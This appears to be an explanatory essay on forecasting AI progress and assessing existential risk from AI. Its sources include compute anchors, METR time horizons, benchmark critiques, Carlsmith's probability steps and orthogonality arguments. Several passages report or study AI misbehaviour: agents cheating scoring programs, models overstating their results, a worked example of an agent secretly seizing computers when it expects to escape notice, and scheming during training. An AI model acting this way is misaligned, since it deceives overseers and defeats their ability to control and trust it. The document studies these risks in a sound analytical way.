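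A different method gives a much lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains multiply to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

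| Assumed growth per year | Combined factor | Years from 10^24 to 10^41 | Delay if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 trends, without ceilings and with methods improving at the faster rate | 2.6 | 40 | 2.4 years |
| Computation ×5 | 5 | 24 | 1.4 years |
| Computation ×5, efficiency ×1.9 | 9.5 | 17 | 1 year |
| Computation ×5, efficiency ×6 | 30 | 11.5 | 8 months |

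The last column shows that when growth is fast, the estimate of the brain's computing power has little effect on the date. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 spans four factors of ten, but at thirtyfold growth, moving from the low end to the high end delays the date by less than three years. Choosing the first row instead of the last changes the wait by more than 28 years.

Multiplying the two growth rates assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a new design saves about 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, so they may have missed many gains of this kind. But such gains depend on computation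 continuing to grow, and efficiency would improve more slowly if that growth stopped. Davidson thinks the effect is small for the figures AI companies use, because the companies probably measure their progress every few months.

Someone also has to pay for this growth. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. Ten years of fivefold annual growth would multiply the computation by nearly 10 million. Even if the price of computation halved every two and a half years, the final run would cost about $61 trillion, roughly half of the world's annual output. Long before then, growth in computation would have to slow or prices would have to fall much faster. The table therefore shows how sensitive the dates are, and its later rows shouldn't be read as forecasts.

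### Would another design need as much?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, criticized the whole approach in 2021, arguing that the amount of a resource the brain uses doesn't tell us how much a different design would need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with that much power.

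His main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 put the brain's computation at 10^13 operations a second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed by then, but human-level AI did not arrive. In an imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky has Moravec defend the date by saying that even two tenfold errors would shift it by only about seven years. This defense, like the last column of the table, allows for mistakes in counting the brain's operations but not for the mistake of assuming that the count determines the date.

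Yudkowsky also gave a reason why a well-designed AI might need far fewer operations than the brain. Nerve cells almost never fire more than a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true.

He thought the date of AGI depended on three things: how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but the second is much harder to quantify, and he said we know almost nothing about the third. He was still confident that AGI would come eventually, because people keep working on the problem and brains show that it can be solved. He accepted the existence proof and something like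 Bostrom's conjecture, but denied that anyone could derive a year from them.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended Cotra's method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He agrees with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out to him, but still finds the method useful for setting limits on AI timelines. For example, if rerunning evolution would produce general intelligence, then once people can afford 10^41 operations, a shortage of computation can no longer explain why AGI hasn't arrived.

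This is a good answer to the charge of false precision, and Cotra had spread her probabilities over a very wide range. But the limits are not firm. The evolution figure counts only the animals' nervous systems, and a simulation would also need to include the world they lived in, which could take much more computation. A design more efficient than the brain could also need less than any of the anchors. Karnofsky's defence therefore does not resolve Yudkowsky's third unknown.

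### The anchors in 2026

Developers passed the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 operations some time ago. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 human lifetimes by Cotra's estimate. The model was not AGI, so 10^24 operations were not enough with the methods of the time. Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor had its median at 10^27, so this doesn't refute it.

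In a rare disclosure on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the announcement, pointed out that Anthropic's most powerful models may have used more.

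*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude needed. Most large developers keep these figures secret, so published growth rates rely partly on outsiders' guesses. The fivefold trend is still correct if those guesses have always been too high by the same factor. But if the error has grown, computation has been growing more slowly than that, and better algorithms must account for more of the progress.

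McCandlish also said much of the recent improvement had come from algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasters extrapolate what is easy to graph. Cotra did include better methods in her model, but she assumed they would improve efficiency by at most about 1.4-fold a year, which is slower than even Patel and Han's low estimate.

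A rate can also change suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for the error its models make in predicting text, measured after pretraining and before any further training. That error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier trend would not have predicted this.

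Cotra's requirements were for the methods of 2020, so a comparison with today's models has to allow for later improvements. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for six years, it has improved about 47,000-fold, and a run of 10^26 operations in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10^30 in 2020. That is half of the 10^31 that Cotra gave for a neural network with a short horizon. With the same estimate of the brain but Patel and Han's 44-fold gain, the run is equivalent to only 4 × 10^27, more than 2,000 times too small.

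## What evidence changes estimates of how fast AI advances?

Forecasts based on the brain depend on how much computation an unknown design would need. A forecaster can avoid estimating this by measuring what AI systems do each year and extending the trend.

Measurements of AI progress must all use the same scale, because if a test gets easier, scores rise even when the systems haven't improved. They must also include the number of problems attempted, because "the model solved 40 problems" doesn't give a success rate. And a forecaster needs a reason to expect the trend to continue, since past scores are consistent with many different futures.

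It is hard to find a fixed scale for measuring AI progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" needs an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores don't have this property. On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, going from 0% to 5% could change the world, while going from 90% to 95% might matter much less. Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is usually better, but the scores don't show by how much.

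### Measuring tasks by the time people need

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures.

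If t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and k is 1. The agent should then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

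The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent takes, and an agent usually finishes a "two-hour" task much faster than a person would. Even at a model's 50% horizon, its success rate varies widely among tasks of the same length. Among tasks that take people about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

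### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's original study in March 2025 found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend in January with more tasks and newer models. The long-run figure hardly changed, but recent growth looked much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave another update in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

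The last column of this table shows how long it would take, at each rate, to get from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.0 years |
| Since 2023, measured in January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.0 years |
| Since 2024, measured in January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.4 years |
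| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.7 years |

All of these dates depend on growth staying exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But an S-shaped curve also looks exponential before it levels off, so a good fit doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

A forecast of continued growth has to be based on what causes the growth. One cause is the computation used in training, which cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long at any plausible price. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer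 can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm. This is some reason to expect the trend to continue for checkable tasks, but much less for other tasks.

### How fixed is the scale?

METR's choice of tasks affects the trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

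Errors in the human times affect the estimated rate less than the horizon itself. On a logarithmic graph, multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler recalculated the figures under various assumptions in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

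ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, they finished them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. METR would then be underestimating the length of the long tasks, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth since then comes from moving through the range where longer tasks are little harder than short ones.

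But the horizon kept growing past 30 minutes. METR puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320. The horizon doubled about every 113 days between the two releases, and all of that growth was above the easy stretch of the scale. Two models are a small sample, and METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, but the uneven scale can't explain most of the recent speed.

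The best models now succeed at nearly all the older tasks, so the few remaining failures determine their scores and the estimates become very uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Memorised answers and false successes

Sceptics have good evidence that benchmark scores can rise even when models have not improved. Suppose one model can solve half the problems on a benchmark, and next year's model is no better but has memorised the answers to 40% of the other half from its training data. The score rises from 50% to 70%. This contamination distorts estimates of pace when newer models have memorised more of the answers than older ones. If every model had memorised the same share, all the scores would be too high, but there would be no false trend.

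Faulty tests can hide progress. The flaws OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified affected about 82 of its 500 problems, so a model that had not memorised any answers might have scored no higher than about 84%, however good it became.

Agents can also get credit without doing the work, for example by exploiting a mistake in the program that scores them. METR checks for this, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If reviewers miss such cheating more often on long tasks, the latest models look better than they are.

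Another objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while much real work depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing goals. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That result is from early 2025, so it shows little about today's models, but it does show that a horizon measured on tidy tasks will overstate what the same model can do in an ordinary job.

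METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models may therefore be improving quickly at work they still do badly. Two coarse ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

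### Forecasts of the horizon

In April and May 2026, the expert panel that gave 2050 as its median year for AGI also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

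The experts in effect predicted a slowdown. The horizon would have to double every 216 days to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December, slower than even the trend from 2019 to 2025. If it had doubled every 131 days, it would have reached 5.8 hours.

The median expert also gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Metavert gives a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more for models with an 80% horizon of three to four hours, so the 50% horizon is at least four or five times as long. If the working week in METR's November update is a 50% horizon and the ratio is still about five, the best 80% horizon is already around eight hours. This comparison is rough because the new tasks differ from the old ones.

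Ajeya Cotra, who devised the biological anchors and has since joined METR, also underestimated the pace. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend had given her somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case growth had sped up (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. She concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, although she didn't take the exact figure literally.

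Forecasters had made a similar mistake about a harder coding test. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved by any model only from three to five.

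A list of forecasts that underestimated progress can mislead, because people tend to notice those forecasts. Another survey overestimated it, predicting that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% by the end of 2025, when it was 81%. The horizon forecasts still give anyone who had expected progress in software skills to slow down a good reason to expect the slowdown later or not at all.

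### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to an ordinary job. It gives AI agents real projects that freelancers had been paid to do, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

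This is strong evidence about ability, because it has a denominator and human judges. Its economic meaning depends on what it costs to find out whether the agent has succeeded. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $50, and checking the result costs $200. A client who tries the agent first spends $250 every time, and another $1,000 whenever the agent fails:

| Agent's success rate | Average cost of trying the agent first |
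|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1,225 |
| 21% | $1,040 |
| 41.3% | $837 |

The agent saves money only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. Its score could therefore rise from 2.5% to 21% without affecting freelancers, and after another rise of the same size the agent could take much of their work. The threshold would be lower if checking were cheaper, and it could be close to 100% in a job where a mistake does great damage. So a long period without economic effects is weak evidence that abilities have stopped improving.

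### First successes and frequencies

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version eight days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before.

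Like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, this refutes the claim that AI cannot do new mathematics but gives no success rate, because we don't know how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. If a company publishes 300 solutions to open problems, its models may have attempted 400 problems and solved 75%, or attempted 30,000 and solved 1%. A mathematician deciding whether to give a problem to a model needs to know the success rate and the cost of each attempt. Companies could make the success rate clear by publishing a list of problems before their models start work.

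A first success is evidence about how fast AI advances if people had predicted its date. The expert panel's 2025 forecast for a Millennium Prize problem was a 60% chance by 2040, or about 6% a year if the chance was the same every year. AI has since solved two of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem and, two months later, the Riemann hypothesis.

Suppose a forecaster had thought it 90% likely that the yearly chance of a solution was 6%, and 10% likely that it was 50%. A solution in the first year should raise the probability of the higher rate from 10% to 48%. The second solution is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same improvement in the models may have produced both. This forecaster should now expect much faster progress in mathematics.

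### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI can do AI research, progress may speed up, so forecasters look for direct evidence of acceleration. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusual access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

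Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lewis's problem with scales also applies to "twice as fast", which relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Nobody knows whether a point at the top of that index means as much as a point lower down.

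Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions people drew from the assessment. He moved strongly towards the first, that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderately towards the second, that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computation for experiments hasn't yet cancelled out the extra labour AI provides. The shortage could still do so later, when there is much more labour and hardly any more computation.

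Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, is the best evidence on the other side. It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew about the method. The test is hard to repeat because discoveries soon enter the training data, so each new generation of models must be tested on a newer discovery.

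The two findings are compatible. Researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, so a model that does these things well can speed up a laboratory even if it produces no good research ideas. Epoch AI's test is a reason to doubt that AI can soon replace the people who come up with those ideas, but it covers only one method, and both models that failed have successors.

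The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to use the speed-up to predict when an AI will be so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group used to base this prediction on time horizons, but found it unclear which horizon, if any, would correspond to such an AI. It now gives most weight to "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

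Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the target corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But the starting value is very uncertain. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4, though people tend to overestimate this. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the same growth rate, reaching the target would take 13 months from an uplift of 4 and 44 months from 1.04.

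### From code to products

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software for people to use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match coding activity either.

One explanation is that coding is only part of the work. If it takes up a share s of the time needed to release a product, and AI makes it a times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

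1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

A rise of 180% means a = 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, the formula gives a 1.3-fold increase in releases, which matches the observed increase. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56% unless AI also sped up design, testing and approval. Another explanation is that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. The 180% is also the top of a range, so the typical gap may be smaller.

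The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, though it expects this growth to slow. Customers clearly think AI is worth paying for, but a company's spending on AI is a cost, and the benefit appears in output only if the company produces more or needs fewer people.

A forecaster who keeps ability, research automation and economic effect apart can let each finding change the estimates it bears on:

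| Finding | Ability | Research automation | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon doubling every few months | Large rise for checkable software work | Some rise, since much research involves such work | Small rise |
| Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% | Large rise for self-contained projects | Small rise | Some rise, depending on the cost of checking |
| Proofs of famous conjectures | Large rise in mathematics | Small rise | Almost none |
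| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Some rise in the expected pace | Large rise, limited by the missing evidence | Almost none for now |
| Epoch AI's test | Almost none | A fall for inventing methods | Almost none |
| Coding activity up far more than releases | Almost none | Small fall, if research has similar bottlenecks | A fall in the near term |

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

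In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a quantitative scenario of how AI might automate coding by early 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By August 2026, they had raised that estimate to roughly 70% to 90%.

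The individual grades varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The 80% time horizon grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the expected speed, depending on the reading, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

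Uplift also got a low grade, but mostly because the authors now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. One of them commented on Second Thoughts that they had revised the level of uplift more than its rate of growth.

An overall grade depends on how much each prediction counts. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computation, so the authors averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the method that made their scenario look less accurate, and it is probably the better one, since predictions about computation are only indirectly about what AI can do.

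The date comes from stretching the scenario's timeline, which had coding fully automated about 21 months after publication. At 75% of that speed, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. At 65%, it would take 32 months, until December. This assumes that progress will stay behind the scenario by the same proportion. A February revision allowed for slower growth in computation and in the number of researchers, which moved the date to mid-2028.

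METR's assessment is that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that AI development is several months ahead of the scenario, in which AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. But the doubling includes speedup from all causes, and AI may account for little more than half of the increase. If so, AI alone has made progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and development is still behind the scenario.

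*Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new measurements. Its authors had moved their forecasts the other way during 2025, expecting automated coding later at the end of the year than at the start. Since August, their forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed the work down, the milestones would arrive later, but the delay would not show that the forecasts were wrong about the technology.

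## What do arguments that AI could be catastrophic establish?

Even if we knew exactly when AI would surpass people at every kind of work, we wouldn't know whether the result would be a disaster. The best-known arguments that it could be a disaster are about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In these arguments, the catastrophe doesn't require anyone to misuse the AI. It happens because a very capable system pursues a goal its makers didn't intend, and people are in its way or own something it can use.

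Most arguments that AI could be catastrophic rely on two theses, neither of which includes a probability. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and the instrumental convergence thesis is about what many agents would have reason to do.

### Almost any goal

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave both theses their standard wording. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent with any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

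Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On that definition, the orthogonality thesis is hard to deny. A program that searches for the best plan needs some measure of "best", and the search works the same way whether that measure is the number of patients cured or the number of digits of pi calculated. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system can't represent a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

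The thesis refutes the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good because it would understand what is right. Bostrom draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if there are moral facts that every fully rational being would act on, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who may be irrational but could still plan brilliantly.

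The thesis gives no reason to expect one goal rather than another. The graph has a point for an AI that calculates pi forever and a point for one devoted to human welfare. Bostrom explains in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower, more practical thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are physically possible, and that people who could build human-level AI could build it with any goal. If he is right, they could also build it with a good one.

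Bostrom writes that an AI that only calculates pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That is a claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't support it. He also made it before anyone had trained large language models on human writing. Those models learn a great deal about human values during training, although knowing what people value is different from pursuing it. Turning one of them into an AI that only calculates pi would take deliberate work.

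### Reasons to seek power

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, an AI that calculates pi would produce more digits if it had more computers, and fewer if somebody switched it off. So an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could still come into conflict with people.

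The words "many" and "likely" in the thesis leave room for exceptions, and Bostrom gives several. An agent's powerful rivals may already have taken everything worth having. Another agent may change its final goal so that others will trust its promises. The thesis describes a tendency, and its strength depends on the agent's goal and what the agent stands to lose.

Suppose an agent cares only about finishing a task and has a 95% chance of finishing it as instructed. Secretly seizing extra computers would raise that chance to 99%, but if people notice, they will shut the agent down and the task will fail. Seizing the computers improves its odds only if the chance of escaping notice is above 96% (0.95/0.99). Now suppose the task is so hard that the agent has only a 10% chance without the extra computers, but still 99% with them. Seizing them then improves its odds if the chance of escaping notice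 is above about 10%. The agent has the same goal and intelligence in both cases, and only the difficulty of the task differs. If the agent also cared about following rules, it might not seize the computers in either case.

### An objection about the word "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the argument that AI poses an existential risk because it may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, and because any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They object that "intelligence" changes meaning between these two premises. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, which on their view includes the ability to step back and question one's own goals. The second premise, known as orthogonality, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving whatever goal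 one already has. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the word keeps one meaning throughout, and they think at least one premise is false in that case.

One reply is that a machine may not need to question its goals to take control. Instrumental intelligence applied to science, business, persuasion and computer security could be enough. Even a machine that could question its goals might keep them. It could argue very well that calculating pi is pointless and still go on calculating it, just as people who accept the arguments against eating meat often go on eating it. It would also have an instrumental reason to keep the goal, because it would calculate fewer digits if it gave the goal up.

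The reply shows that both premises can be true with a single meaning of "intelligence". Minds that reflect widely might still tend to adopt better goals, but neither side has data on how often they do. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage. Even if their objection fails, the argument they attack shows only that a superintelligent AI could have a dangerous goal. To conclude that it probably would, we need to know which goals developers are likely to produce.

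### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, who had earlier estimated the brain's computing power, worked out a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

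| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
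| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The steps are bridging premises, and the two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, bear mainly on the third and fourth. They make those steps believable but don't establish how probable they are. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined the evidence for claims closely related to Carlsmith's. It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in the objectives people give them, but no public example at that time of a misaligned AI seeking power.

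The table also shows that evidence about speed can raise the total only so far. If the first step became certain and the other numbers stayed the same, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. Doubling the probability that safe systems are much harder to build would double the total. Fast progress could still raise the risk by more than the first row suggests, because developers would have less time to learn how to make the systems safe. A forecaster who believed this would have to raise the later probabilities too.

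Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. All of his figures are personal judgements, and other people who used the same steps reached very different totals. Among the reviewers of his report, the philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI, went above 77%. (Whether even 5% would justify costly precautions is a question about decisions, which no forecast answers.)

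Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. He saw in it what Yudkowsky had called the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which an event is made to look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. People seldom put 98% on a step in a long argument, even when the earlier steps make it almost certain. Small errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Raising every one of Carlsmith's figures by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, would make the total about 13%, and lowering every figure by ten points would make it 1.6%.

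Each step's probability should also assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. Suppose three steps all depend on whether alignment is hard, and that hard and easy are equally likely. If alignment is hard, each step independently has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The chance of all three is then 36.5%. Multiplying each step's overall chance of 50% gives only 12.5%, because it ignores that the steps tend to happen together.

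Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each is conditional on the earlier steps, and Carlsmith, who knew of the problem, defined his that way. His critics have to say which figure is too low and why. Someone who argues simply that AI will take over because it will be smarter than people relies on most of the same steps, and in effect gives each a probability of 100%.

### Counting the possible goals

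Another way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is to count the goals an AI could have. Only a tiny share of them are compatible with human welfare, so, the argument goes, a trained AI will probably have a bad one. Carlsmith discussed a more careful version in a 2023 report on scheming, which means behaving well during training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, but developers want only a few of the possible goals. Training rewards behaviour, and a schemer behaves well, so there seem to be many more ways for training to produce a schemer than a model with the intended goal.

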